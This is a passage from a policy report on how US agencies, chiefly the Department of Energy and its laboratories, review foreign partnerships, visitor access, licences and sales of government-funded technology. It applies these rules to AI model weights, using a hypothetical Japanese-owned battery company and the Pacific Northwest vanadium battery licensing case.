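| 10 February to 12 March | The laboratory and company negotiate the terms | They cannot agree on who will own the weights or which companies in the group may use them |
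| 15 March | The contracting officer approves the agreement, or the laboratory brings it under a master scope | The officer finds that the final terms differ from those the offices reviewed |
| 29 March | The company's engineers start work | DOE has not finished its checks on an engineer, or the laboratory refuses access |
| By February 2032 | Headquarters reviews the project again | The offices no longer agree to it |

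The 20 business days in this example last 29 calendar days, just inside the 30 days that the CRADA statute gives an agency to respond. If the laboratory sent the agreement to both reviews at once, they would finish at about the same time. The target is not firm, however, because headquarters can meet it by replying that it needs longer. An office's silence does not count as consent, since the contracting officer may approve only after every office has agreed.

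The counterintelligence office is probably the most likely source of delay. If it found that the Japanese parent runs a factory with a Chinese battery maker, it would ask whether the model could reach that factory. The parties might resolve this by naming the group companies that may hold the weights. If the office still objected, the 2026 intelligence order described earlier would send the dispute to Under Secretary level. The policy itself does not say who would settle a disagreement among the six.

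If the parent were Chinese and the grade still yellow, the formal timetable would be the same, although the counterintelligence office would presumably examine the proposal much more closely. A red grade would add the exemption process before 11 January, and the policy sets no time limit for that process.

The company's foreign ownership also affects whether the laboratory may prefer it to a competitor. Section 3710a favours business units located in the United States that agree to manufacture there, which would include the Ohio factory. The August order summarises the same duty for contractors but refers to "U.S.-owned businesses", which would exclude it. The statute takes precedence over an order, but a cautious laboratory might still favour an American-owned rival. The laboratory must also include a clause on American competitiveness and, where its contract requires it, consult the US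 Trade Representative about foreign participation.

Secrecy after signing matters for a trained model because its weights are a record that someone could request under freedom of information law. The laboratory and the company can ask DOE to protect information from a CRADA for up to 30 years if they justify the period in writing. This protection keeps the weights from the public but does not limit what the company's staff do with them.

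Five years is a long time in AI. DOE revises the matrix annually, so it could issue four or five editions before headquarters had to review the project again. The policy requires the laboratory's senior counterintelligence officer to review any change of foreign party in a memorandum of understanding, the preliminary document that often precedes a joint project, but it doesn't state the same requirement for CRADAs. If a Chinese company bought the Japanese parent in 2029, DOE would have to rely on the agreement's own terms or on someone noticing the sale.

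### A government-run laboratory

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, signs CRADAs under the same statute but is government-run, so its director can approve them if the department allows it. When a partner is foreign-controlled, section 3710a and Executive Order 12591 require the director to consider how the partner's government treats American companies and protects technology.

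These are mainly questions about a country's laws and trade practices. The Ohio company would do well on them because Japan is a close ally, and the review might never consider its parent's Chinese factory. Neither the statute nor the order requires a graded list of topics or agreement from a counterintelligence office. Commerce may have internal rules that go further, but the general law leaves much to one director's discretion.

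NIST's simpler procedure lets one official decide in days, and a small company knows whom to ask. DOE's six reviews make it less likely that a project passes because one person missed something, but each added office can delay a harmless project. The NIST approach seems sufficient for a published measurement method, but a director would be wise to ask for counterintelligence advice before sending unpublished weights to a multinational group, even where no rule requires it.

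### Vetting the people who gain access

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (Order 142.3C, 31 March 2026) requires a decision, separate from approval of the CRADA, for each foreign national who would use a DOE site, information or technology, in person or remotely. A Japanese engineer who logs in to a laboratory computer from Ohio therefore needs approval. So does a permanent resident, although export law does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a laboratory cannot rely on one check to satisfy the other.

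The laboratory has to explain what the person would see and why, say which DOE programme would benefit, and compare the request with the matrix. People affiliated with countries of risk or state sponsors of terrorism fill in an additional questionnaire. Other foreign researchers submit a signed CV that lists all their jobs since the age of 18 and has no gaps in the past ten years. If someone has ties to several countries, the strictest country's rules apply. Only an American citizen may approve access.

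Approval lasts up to four years at a time, or up to two if the person's country is on DOE's sensitive list, the work takes place in a more tightly guarded area, or the subject is sensitive. It cannot outlast the person's immigration status. A Chinese engineer at the Ohio company would need at least one renewal during a three-year project.

DOE's counterintelligence office also arranges "indices checks" with other government agencies. The checks remain valid for two years. For nationals of countries of risk, the laboratory must have the results before access begins, and DOE recommends entering requests at least 45 days ahead. In the timetable above, a request on 10 February would allow a start on 29 March. If the laboratory had entered the request when the proposal went to headquarters, the engineers could have started two weeks earlier, once the contracting officer approved the agreement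 on 15 March.

In an emergency, the site can ask a counterintelligence officer for a consultation instead of waiting for the checks. The head of the field office and the senior counterintelligence officer must agree that the circumstances are exceptional, and the site cannot use this option to hire someone. If a person from a country of risk wants access to red work, the site can use this option only 60 days after the request. That person also goes through the enhanced review described in the section on classification.

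Counterintelligence officers advise on access but do not decide it. If the official who approves visits disagrees with the officer's assessment, the head of the field office decides. If the head of the field office also disagrees with the officer, the headquarters office overseeing the laboratory takes up the case with the director of intelligence and counterintelligence. An under secretary settles any remaining dispute.

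The order also has rules for daily supervision. Hosts need enough technical knowledge to understand what their guests are doing, and a reasonable number of guests to watch. An employee from a country of risk may not host visitors from sensitive countries or, without a waiver, directly supervise a contractor employee who holds a security clearance. The host's knowledge is particularly important in an AI project, because copying a folder of model weights can look like ordinary work to someone who does not know what the folder contains.

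Several groups and activities are exempt:

- People who hold American citizenship along with another.
- Public events, and unclassified events outside the United States.
- Information on non-sensitive subjects that is already public, or that the laboratory has documented it will publish and share widely.
- Information that members of a formal international project, such as the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, have agreed to share.

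The publication exemption could cover much of the battery project if the laboratory had committed to releasing the model and the subject was not on DOE's sensitive list. Site visits would still need approval. The order also keeps the exception for ordinary users of many research facilities, which exempts them from the matrix review but not from the other requirements.

A stricter rule applies to the nuclear weapons complex. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter the Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia laboratories, nuclear weapons plants, or sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. Areas open to the public are exempt. Only the Energy Secretary, or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration for its own sites, can waive the ban. Each waiver covers one case, and the official must certify in writing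 to the congressional defence committees that it serves national security. Belarus is also a country of risk, but the ban covers its citizens only if they are agents of one of the four states. Such an "agent" could be a citizen of any country.

If the Ohio company had chosen Livermore as its partner, its Chinese engineer would have needed such a waiver to join the work on site. The wording concerns admittance to facilities, so its effect on remote log-ins is less clear.

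These rules also do not apply inside the partner company. Once the company owns weights and keeps them on its own servers, it decides which of its employees can open them, subject to the contract and export law. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security work, NSPM-11, addresses this weakness among AI developers by having the government help them vet their staff. A battery manufacturer that has never handled valuable model weights might find such help more useful than another federal inspection, but the memorandum is aimed at AI companies.

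### The dispute over Chinese nationals

In January 2026 eleven senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to replace case-by-case vetting with a ban on Chinese citizens working at the national laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval to work there in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents. These approvals granted access, not security clearances.

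The senators argue that Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and that Beijing intimidates people overseas. Vetting can find past affiliations, but it cannot fully address this concern because it cannot predict whether an official will later pressure an honest researcher. The senators also doubt that DOE can properly examine so many applicants while China conceals people's ties to the Communist Party. They linked the request to the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to speed up science with AI.

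Cotton and Lee wrote again in June, as IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported. Their letter, published in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, cites DOE data for fiscal 2025:

| Type of access by Chinese nationals | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Short visits | about 1,900 |
| Long research assignments | about 1,300 |
| Employment | about 2,100 |
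| Uses of on-site research facilities, in person or remotely | more than 5,000 |

Senator Joni Ernst's office counted a much larger total of more than 28,000 visits by Chinese nationals between September 2021 and August 2024, along with 1,608 by Russians and 304 by Iranians, according to RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Washington Free Beacon article. The Chinese visits average more than 9,000 a year, close to the sum of the four categories above, so the count may include facility users. It also counts visits, so one scientist who came ten times could appear ten times.

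These figures don't show how many people worked on AI, or on yellow or red topics. In their June letter, the senators asked DOE how many Chinese nationals have access to controlled technology, which is more useful to know than how many enter its sites. The figures also measure exposure, not loss. Two people with access to an unreleased model may present more danger than two thousand employees working on openly published physics.

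Proposed legislation would restrict access further. The GATE Act, which Cotton and Lee introduced in March 2025, is stuck in a Senate committee, and its sponsors blame Democrats. A House intelligence bill would withhold intelligence funding from laboratories that do not restrict access by nationals of designated countries, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

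The third proposal, which Cotton and Representative Pat Harrigan prepared in August, would close all 17 national laboratories to citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. According to RIA Novosti, only the Energy Secretary could grant exceptions, with the agreement of the head of DOE's intelligence and counterintelligence office, and Congress would have to be notified of each one within 30 days. A Secretary who had to consider thousands of applications personally would probably grant very few, so the bill would be close to a complete ban in practice.

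One argument for open recruitment is that it benefits the laboratories. Department of Energy policy describes international collaboration and scientific openness as "a bedrock" of American research. A laboratory that hires a strong machine-learning scientist from China gains that person's skill and knowledge, including of methods that Chinese groups use. If the United States turns the scientist away, a competitor, possibly one in China, may benefit instead. Laboratories also compete with private AI companies for staff, and excluding a large group of candidates would make hiring harder.

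Defenders of the current system can add that it already restricts the most sensitive work by closing the weapons laboratories to Chinese citizens and requiring high-level approval for red topics elsewhere. A complete ban would therefore mostly affect green and yellow research, much of which the laboratories intend to publish. It would also not stop insiders of other nationalities, including Americans whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited.

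This defence depends on laboratories classifying their work correctly. If a laboratory grades an important training method yellow when it should be red, a Chinese researcher can work on it after the ordinary checks. Researchers also learn from colleagues about work their access forms don't cover. The senators' argument is strongest for unpublished AI methods and weights, where one person can carry away most of the value, and weakest for research that will soon be public. Congress could therefore require enhanced review for yellow AI work with unpublished weights and leave open research alone. This would give more reviews to an office that already has many, but laboratories would lose far fewer recruits than under a ban.

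### Ownership and foreign partners in the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission brings the laboratories together with companies and universities to build AI models for science. Its contract terms, in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), are more specific about AI than the CRADA rules. Each funded team signs an "other transaction" with DOE, a flexible agreement that is neither a grant nor a procurement contract. The team then signs a short Bridge Agreement with the laboratory under the CRADA statute, and usually a data use agreement that covers models and weights. No money passes between the company and the laboratory.

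A "Foreign Entity" cannot receive or share in an award without a waiver. The main agreement defines the term more narrowly than Policy 485.1A does, covering foreign governments, international bodies, and organisations that are neither set up to do business in the United States nor physically present there. The Ohio battery company would therefore be eligible for funding. Its work with the laboratory would remain a foreign engagement, because the Bridge Agreement refers to DOE's policy on foreign ownership, so the six-office review would presumably still apply. The Bridge Agreement also cites the access order that Order 142.3C replaced, and DOE should correct the number before anyone signs.

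The terms are much stricter for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus. No project team member may be owned, controlled or directed by one of these countries at any time during the agreement. DOE can add a country to the list on its own authority. The awardee must immediately report any change of ownership involving a listed country and send DOE a list of all project staff every year. Nearly all the work must take place in the United States.

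DOE reviews the participants after selecting them and during the project. It can remove a person, restrict access to data, withhold or recover a payment, or end the agreement. Participants cannot appeal its decision. This is harsher than DOE's framework for ordinary grants, under which a removed individual can ask for reconsideration.

Allied governments can also take part in the Genesis Mission through partnerships with DOE. In June 2026, DOE announced a $1 billion partnership with Japan, and DOE laboratories formed working groups with Japanese research institutions, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026). If DOE runs any of this work as a formal international project, the exemption in Order 142.3C could let Japanese scientists receive shared information without individual approvals.

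The data use agreement gives each party ownership of what it develops alone, and both parties joint ownership of what they develop together. For a model that they adapt from an existing one by further training, it offers a choice:

- The party that does the training owns the new weights, subject to the licence on the original model.
- The parties own the new weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for its particular task. Each licenses its part to the other for the project and for government purposes.

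Which option the parties choose matters less for security than who holds a usable copy. Under the third option, the company still needs the architecture to run its weights, so a thief who broke into its network would find both. Joint ownership has a different weakness, because American copyright law generally lets a co-owner grant non-exclusive licences without asking the other. The agreement therefore relies on separate limits on transfer under every option.

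The awardee needs DOE's written approval to give non-public data or rights in project inventions to an entity with ownership or control from one of the listed countries, and this limit has no end date. A second limit, called "U.S. First Deployment", covers entities with ownership or control from any foreign country and lasts for two years after the main agreement ends. "Data" includes model weights, so the Ohio company would need DOE's consent to send the finished weights to its parent in Japan during that time. Read literally, the second limit also covers the company itself because it is foreign-owned, so it should ask DOE to approve its own access before the project starts.

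Both limits exempt free licences to the general public. A team barred from selling its weights to a Japanese affiliate may therefore be able to publish them for everyone, including users in China. One version of the Bridge Agreement commits the parties to releasing their data, code and weights as open source once they are final. DOE can defend open release by arguing that it gives American companies the same access as foreign ones, whereas a private sale would give one foreign buyer an advantage. That reasoning is sound for a tool whose value comes from wide use, but weak for a battery model that a foreign manufacturer with larger factories could exploit faster than any American firm.

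The agreement also requires the parties to test a model for harmful uses before release if it could help someone design a pathogen, make chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They may restrict access to such a model or decline to publish it. They may not upload protected data to a public AI service unless the owner permits it and a setting prevents the service from training on the data. They must also keep training logs and records of model versions, which would help an investigator work out what a departing employee could have taken.

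The agreement also covers the risk that worried the Transportation Department's Neil Chaudhry, a start-up that fails. If DOE decides, in its sole judgement, that a company's bankruptcy or financial distress creates an unmanageable risk that a listed country will obtain the technology, all rights and access end immediately. The company must then secure the material. A bankruptcy court might not enforce the clause as written, because American law limits contract terms that take effect when a company becomes insolvent. Even if the court did, copies of the weights could remain on the failed company's machines.

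## Reviewing a licence or sale of government-funded AI

A licence to a finished model can give a company as much technology as a joint project would, but the Department of Energy (DOE) reviews licences less. DOE policy sends a foreign company's cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to six headquarters offices for review, but the policy does not cover a licence without a CRADA. The contractor that runs the laboratory therefore decides most licences itself, and protection depends on the checks it chooses to make and the terms it negotiates.

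### What a laboratory can license

A licence permits someone to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Screeners therefore need to know what the laboratory could forbid, which differs for each part of an AI system.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, such as a new training method, but only in the country that granted it. If a laboratory patents a method in the United States but not in China, a Chinese company can read the patent and use the method at home without a licence. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2024), an audit of how laboratories and universities license inventions that DOE paid for, therefore treats the risk in patent licences as economic, concerning which country will profit from the invention. The audit did not examine licences to unpublished weights and code, where secrecy matters much more.

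Copyright protects source code. Most DOE laboratory staff work for a contractor, and the laboratory contracts let the contractor claim copyright in software with DOE's permission. It is doubtful that copyright protects model weights, because it covers human expression and a training program calculates the weights. A laboratory that licenses weights therefore relies mainly on its contract and on trade secret law. The contract binds only the licensee. If an employee of the licensee posts the weights online, the laboratory can sue the licensee, but it will have difficulty stopping people who download the file without knowing where it came from.

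The laboratory may also hold protected data. Section 3710a lets an agency withhold commercially valuable results of a CRADA from the public, normally for up to five years. The technology transfer clause in Fermilab's contract allows the contractor to license such data to companies outside the project. A later licensee could therefore obtain a training set without the review the original partner went through.

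The main federal licensing rules, described below, apply only to inventions. An agency that licenses unpatentable weights or data can include the same terms in its contract, but the rules do not require it to.

### Code that federal employees write

US copyright law does not protect works that federal employees create as part of their official duties. GAO reports, for example, carry a notice that they have no copyright protection in the United States and that anyone may reproduce them. The exclusion applies to code that federal employees write at government-run laboratories, but not to code written by a contractor's staff. Government-run laboratories include NIST and the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one of DOE's 17 national laboratories that the department operates itself.

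Suppose NIST employees write a program for testing AI models, and the agency gives it to a company under an agreement that forbids passing it on. If the company sends a copy to a supplier anyway, NIST can end the agreement or sue the company for breach of contract. But the supplier made no promise to NIST, and no US copyright prevents it from copying, changing or selling the program. NIST probably can't stop the supplier unless a patent covers the method.

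The agency also has a harder time keeping the program secret. Freedom of information law lets agencies withhold commercial secrets obtained from outsiders, but that exemption generally does not cover what their own staff write. The five-year protection for CRADA results applies only if the program came out of a joint project.

Agencies can partly work around the exclusion of government works from copyright. An agency can pay a contractor to write the code and then have the contractor transfer the copyright to the government. The exclusion also applies only under American law, so an agency may be able to claim copyright in other countries, such as Germany. Ownership is harder to settle when a work includes material from outside the government. GAO's reports carry a notice that some images may belong to others, and the same problem arises when a federal program includes a university's module.

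An agency should not rely on a licence alone when it shares code written by its employees. It should first decide whether it could accept anyone obtaining the code.

### Applying for a licence to a government-owned invention

An applicant for a licence to a government-owned invention follows *Licensing of Government-Owned Inventions* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The application normally gives the company's citizenship or place of incorporation, its business and size, and a plan for developing or marketing the invention. The plan should set out how much the company will invest, its technical and financial resources, the fields in which it will use the invention, and where it will manufacture and sell. The agency keeps the plan confidential.

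The list does not include the company's owners or investors. The start-up described in the section on ownership, which has a foreign state bank behind two layers of funds, could truthfully give Delaware as its place of incorporation without mentioning the bank. The agency can still ask about the funds, because it must be satisfied that the company can carry out the plan, and that depends partly on its investors' money.

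An exclusive licence has to pass more tests, which come from section 209 of the patent statute. The agency must find that:

- exclusivity is a reasonable and necessary incentive for someone to invest in the invention or otherwise bring it into use;
- the licence will serve the public, and its scope is no wider than the incentive requires;
- the applicant has committed itself to putting the invention to practical use within a reasonable time;
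- the licence will not substantially reduce competition or breach antitrust law;
- where a foreign patent is involved, the licence will help the government or American industry in foreign commerce.

Small businesses get first preference for an exclusive licence if they are at least as likely as other applicants to bring the invention into practical use. The agency must announce its intention to grant the licence at least 15 days beforehand and consider any comments. The notice names the invention and the proposed licensee, so a competitor that knows about the licensee's foreign backers can tell the agency. Non-exclusive licences and licences to inventions made under a CRADA need no notice.

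A company that wants either kind of licence to use or sell the invention in the United States must normally agree to manufacture "substantially in the United States". The agency may waive this condition if it cannot find a suitable domestic manufacturer or if American production is not commercially feasible.

This condition works better for batteries than for software. Congress never defined the phrase, and 13 of the 19 universities that GAO surveyed found such terms unclear. DOE officials said they had not defined it because its meaning varies by product and industry. A company that licenses an AI method might train its model in Texas, run it on servers in Ireland and employ most of its engineers in India. It could plausibly claim to have manufactured the product in the United States, even though the condition would have done little to keep the technology there.

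Neither section 209 nor the regulation requires the agency to consider national security. Section 3710a sets a test of how a foreign partner's government treats Americans, which applies when a laboratory chooses CRADA partners. Executive Order 12591 extends a similar test to licences and requires the agency to consult the US Trade Representative. A company from a friendly country with open research programmes passes this test easily, whoever its customers are. The agency can still refuse a licence on security grounds under its general duty to protect the public interest, but the applicant may appeal to the agency's head.

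### Licences from DOE's contractors

Most DOE inventions belong to its contractors, and the government is not a party to the licences they grant. Laboratories and universities had 1,411 active patent licences from DOE-funded work in fiscal 2022, including 863 from DOE's laboratories and other facilities. According to GAO, about 10 percent of the laboratories' licence agreements involved foreign entities. In November 2022, no laboratory had an active exclusive licence with an entity from a country of risk.

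After advertising the technology, the contractor applies American manufacturing rules that go beyond the general law. The Bayh-Dole Act's preference for domestic production covers only exclusive licences for products used or sold in the United States. A 2021 DOE policy extends the requirement to non-exclusive licences, products for foreign markets and owners that manufacture for themselves. A company can ask for a waiver if it offers other benefits. In 2020, under the older rules, a photonics company that had wanted to produce in China agreed instead to stay out of China and other countries of risk and to manufacture in its American facilities for six years.

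Where those rules do not apply, under the clause in Fermilab's contract, the contractor considers whether the licensee will manufacture in the United States. Alternatively, the licensee can show that it has an American business unit and that the country will benefit significantly. A licensee that meets neither condition needs the contracting officer's approval, and the officer has 30 days to act. If a foreign company or government controls the licensee, the contractor also considers how the foreign government treats Americans, using the Trade Representative's published reports.

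The contractor also needs approval before it assigns or exclusively licenses intellectual property to a current employee, someone who left within the past two years, or a company in which such a person is a principal. The rule addresses conflicts of interest, but it also requires a federal official to review a spin-off company while its founder still knows far more about the technology than the patent discloses. A non-exclusive licence to the same founder does not need this approval.

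The clause comes closest to a security review for technology that is classified or sensitive under the Atomic Energy Act. DOE tries to decide within 60 days whether the contractor may transfer such technology. Every licence must also include a warning that exports may need a government licence.

Contractors also have a financial reason to agree to deals. Royalties stay at the laboratory to pay for research and technology transfer, except that 15 percent of any net patent income above 5 percent of the laboratory's budget goes to the Treasury. Inventors may also receive a share. A transfer officer who rejects a licensee gives up visible income to avoid a loss that may never happen.

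### Where counterintelligence staff take part

DOE's laboratories can ask their local counterintelligence offices to vet a licensee. These offices have information that a transfer office cannot obtain. GAO found that the laboratories did not consult these offices consistently, and none of the licensing rules above requires them to.

| Point in the deal | Who normally reviews it | Counterintelligence review |
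|---|---|---|
| Advertising the technology | Transfer office | Not required |
| Application for a licence | Transfer office, sometimes with export control staff or lawyers | Optional |
| Classified technology, or technology sensitive under the Atomic Energy Act | Contracting officer | The clause does not name the counterintelligence office |
| CRADA with a foreign partner, including any licence rights in it | Laboratory, field office and headquarters | Required, under procedures that the counterintelligence office sets |
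| New owner after signing | Transfer office | Not required |

The February 2026 intelligence order may change this in practice if officials read its open-ended list of reviews to include licences.

Without a common rule, laboratories' reviews differ widely. One contractor checked foreign owners with more than 5 percent of a prospective licensee and domestic owners with more than 20 percent. Another ignored foreign owners below 50 percent, so it would not have examined the start-up in the ownership example, in which fund A held 30 percent. A third had no tools for finding second- or third-level owners. Nine of the 17 laboratories used commercial databases of company finances. Only six used DOE's Risk Matrix to judge the technology, though DOE did not require it for licences.

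GAO recommended that DOE say when a licensee needs a counterintelligence review and give laboratories and universities guidance on foreign ownership. DOE agreed. In April 2025 it reported that it had drafted a new transfer clause that would set minimum checks, including counterintelligence reviews. GAO still lists both recommendations as open and records no later progress. Fermilab's transfer clause, dated December 2024, has no such requirement.

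### The battery licence at Pacific Northwest

In the best documented loss of DOE technology through licensing, a series of lawful decisions took a battery invention abroad. Around 2010, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state improved the vanadium flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid. One of them, Gary Yang, left to found UniEnergy Technologies, and the laboratory granted the company a licence in 2012.

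UniEnergy struggled to pay its bills and deliver working projects. It then sublicensed the technology to Dalian Rongke Power, a Chinese manufacturer. *DOE: Lax oversight pushed taxpayer-funded battery tech to China* (Storrow, 2022) dates the sublicence to 2016, while GAO dates it to 2017. The laboratory approved the sublicence, which was consistent with American policy at the time. UniEnergy had also pledged its licence as security for a loan. When UniEnergy defaulted in 2020, the lender sold the company's assets to Vanadis Power, a Dutch company, and the laboratory approved that transfer as well. The laboratory did not end the licence until the summer of 2022.

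NPR (2022), whose investigation revealed the case, stressed that the Chinese company had not stolen anything. DOE investigators found that the laboratory and its licensees had followed the manufacturing laws. They blamed frequent staff turnover, poor records and the laboratory's habit of excusing UniEnergy's missed obligations. They also concluded that the laboratory probably had good grounds to refuse the Dutch transfer, although the company might have challenged a refusal in court.

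Congress responded with the Invent Here, Make Here Act, which tightens restrictions on sending government-funded inventions abroad. At first it applied only to Homeland Security programmes, but its sponsors planned to extend it to DOE and other agencies (Michigan Public, 2023).

The danger is probably greater for AI than in the battery case. A battery company still needs a factory, suppliers and years of engineering after it gets the licence, whereas a company that receives a model's weights can run them the same day.

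### Contract terms and how they fail

GAO lists several ways a foreign company can acquire a licence to DOE-funded technology: a direct licence, a sublicence, a purchase of the licensee, a transfer of the licence in an asset sale or merger, bankruptcy, and default on a loan. In 2024 neither the law nor DOE's regulations prohibited any of them. Contract terms therefore have to prevent each one, and each term has a weakness when the property is an AI model.

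| Term | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Limits the licensee to, say, battery design | The same weights may work for other tasks, and the laboratory cannot see how the licensee uses them |
| Territory | Limits where the licensee may use or sell the technology | A copied file works anywhere, and a patent has no force in a country that did not grant it |
| Consent to sublicences | Lets the laboratory vet each new user | The laboratory may consent, as in the battery case, or the licensee may sell access online without granting a sublicence |
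| Consent to assignment | Stops the licensee from passing on its contract | A buyer of the whole company does not need an assignment |
| Notice of a change of ownership | Tells the laboratory about a new owner | The notice may arrive after the new owner has the weights |
| Ban on use as loan security | Keeps a lender from taking over the licence | The lender may still seize the servers that hold the weights |
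| Termination | Ends the right to use the technology | Copies and know-how remain |

The Code of Federal Regulations forbids a company that licenses a government-owned invention to assign the licence without the agency's approval, "except to the successor of that part of the licensee's business". A foreign company that buys the licensee's whole AI division can therefore take over the licence without asking the agency. An agency that wants a veto over such a sale would have to negotiate a separate promise that the licensee will not sell the division to certain buyers without the agency's consent.

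Buying the licensee's shares is simpler still, because the licensee remains the same legal person and assigns nothing. The licence covers such a sale only if it has a term on changes of control. DOE's 2021 policy requires a report of a change of control within six months, and by then a new parent could have moved the weights to its own network. A useful clause would require notice before the sale closes and let the laboratory end the licence if it objects to the buyer.

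If a licensee goes bankrupt, the laboratory may need the court's permission to end the licence, because bankruptcy law halts most action against the company's assets. However, courts have often held that a patent licensee cannot transfer its licence without the owner's consent, even in bankruptcy. A licence that a lender holds as security is harder to cancel, as Pacific Northwest found. GAO examined standard exclusive licences from 13 laboratories and 13 universities, and fewer than half either prohibited using the licence as security or allowed termination because of it. The final contracts may differ from these templates.

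An agency may end a licence to its invention if the licensee fails to develop the invention, breaks its promise to manufacture in the United States, violates antitrust law, or commits a substantial breach of the contract, among other grounds. Foreign ownership is a ground only if the contract makes it one. Under section 209, the agency may demand reports on the use of the invention only as needed to check compliance. Without a contract term on ownership, the agency therefore has little basis for asking about the licensee's owners later.

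The agency must then give written notice and allow the licensee 30 days to fix the breach or argue against termination. A month is reasonable for fixing a manufacturing plan, but an employee can copy a model in minutes. The contract can reduce this risk by letting the laboratory suspend updates, support and remote access as soon as it sends the notice.

The government's retained rights ensure that the United States can still use an invention it paid for, but they do not stop a foreign owner of the licensee from using it too. When the government exclusively licenses an invention it owns, these rights even let it use the invention on behalf of a foreign government under a treaty.

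### Selling the property outright

A laboratory has less influence after a sale than under a licence, because it has no contract to terminate. DOE's clause allows the contractor to sell intellectual property that it owns, subject to the government's retained rights and to the same competitiveness tests as a licence. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, nonprofit contractors and universities also generally need the agency's approval to sell their US rights in a federally funded invention, but not to transfer those rights to an organisation that manages patents.

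The seller can write restrictions into the sale contract, such as a ban on resale to companies from countries of risk, or a right to buy the property back if the buyer fails. These promises bind the first buyer, but a second buyer may not have agreed to them, and a court may be reluctant to enforce them against a later owner. For unpublished weights, a long exclusive licence with a strong termination clause gives the company almost the same commercial benefit as a sale and leaves the laboratory more control.

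### When CFIUS can step in

CFIUS can review any transaction that gives a foreign person control of an American business in any industry. If a Chinese company tried to buy an American start-up that held a licence to a laboratory model, the committee could impose conditions, and the President could block the purchase or order the buyer to sell. Parties often file voluntarily because the committee can otherwise review the deal after it closes.

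The committee can review a smaller investment only if it gives the investor access or influence and the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The definition of critical technology largely follows the export control lists. Commerce removed its entry for model weights from those lists in November 2026, so a start-up whose only sensitive asset is an unlisted model may no longer count as a critical technology business. A foreign fund could then take a minority stake and a board seat without the committee having power to review the deal. COGR advises university transfer offices to check whether a start-up's technology falls under the export rules. Because the lists change, the offices should repeat the check at each round of investment.

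Recent AI cases have involved equity stakes in chip companies. After a CFIUS review, the Biden administration made Prosperity7, a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in the American start-up Rain AI. In March 2025 Cerebras said the committee had cleared an investment by G42, an Emirati technology company. Neither investor was Chinese, which suggests a laboratory should not limit its ownership checks to DOE's countries of risk.

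A licence with no investment normally falls outside the power of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), even if the licensee is a foreign state company and the licence includes weights, code and training. According to COGR's guidance, a research collaboration that gives a foreign entity technical access can also trigger a review, but this is probably true only if the entity also acquires an interest in an American business. When Congress expanded the committee's powers in 2018, it considered covering some transfers of intellectual property to foreign partners but left them to export control. As a result, neither system automatically reviews the licence of a model that is on no control list. A foreign company that wants to avoid a CFIUS review therefore has a reason to ask for a licence instead of shares.

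### How universities screen foreign licensees

Universities hold more than a third of the active patent licences from DOE-funded work, but they have fewer tools for checking licensees and no access to DOE's local counterintelligence offices. GAO surveyed 19 universities. All reviewed a licensee's ownership in some way, seven used software that searches the government's restricted lists, and two used commercial financial databases. One did thorough checks only on start-ups. DOE has reviewed licensing at its 17 laboratories but not at the 97 universities with licences to its inventions.

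Florida International University publishes a typical procedure in FIU's *License IP to an International Entity*. Before sharing intellectual property with a foreign party, staff do the following:

1. They search the restricted lists for the proposed recipient.
2. They work with the research office to identify and document the property.
3. They determine whether it came from fundamental research or from restricted research.
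4. If it came from restricted research, they find out which export rules cover it and how those rules classify it.
5. They confirm with the export office whether the transfer needs a government licence.

The procedure starts before any contract exists. Showing a foreign company an unpublished patent application or marketing material about restricted research can itself be an export, and so can letting a foreign member of the university's staff read an internal invention report. Screening may therefore come too late if it waits until the licence is ready to sign. The university also warns that later work with a licensee often comes with limits on publication, which can turn open research into restricted research.

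The University of Utah's *Licensing IP to International Entities* describes an export review and a list search before the university signs a licence with a foreign entity. If the technology is controlled, the university may write a plan for who can have access to it and how to protect it on campus. COGR recommends keeping the result of the export review in the licence file, which would help an official who later has to explain why the university approved the deal.

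These procedures mainly check whether a rule controls the technology and whether the licensee is on a list. A private company with quiet state backing passes both checks if it is not listed and no rule controls the AI model it wants to license. FIU's *Sharing and Licensing Intellectual Property* mentions the government's concern about emerging technologies that no export rule covers yet, but describes no separate test for them.

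Datasets can also fall under a Justice Department programme that restricts transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people and companies under their control. According to COGR, universities must check who owns the recipient before sharing such data, and their agreements must prohibit the recipient from passing it on. A hospital dataset for training a medical model may therefore get a stricter review than the model.

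Universities are weakest at following up on their licences. Only one of the 13 university templates that GAO examined required licensees to report on whether they met DOE's American manufacturing rules, compared with seven of 13 at the laboratories. Ten of the 19 universities were unsure which terms a licence to a DOE-funded invention should contain. Most took guidance from other university offices or professional associations.

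### Exclusive licence, non-exclusive licence or open release

A laboratory can license a new model to one company or several, or publish the weights for everyone. These options differ most in what the laboratory can later take back.

| | Exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licences | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the weights | One company and any approved sublicensees | Each licensee | Anyone |
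| What the owner can end | The company's right to use the model, on the grounds in the contract | Each licensee's right, separately | Very little, because common open-source licences last as long as the user follows them |
| Copies after that | The company must delete them if the contract says so, but the owner can hardly verify it | The same problem with every licensee | They remain in use worldwide |
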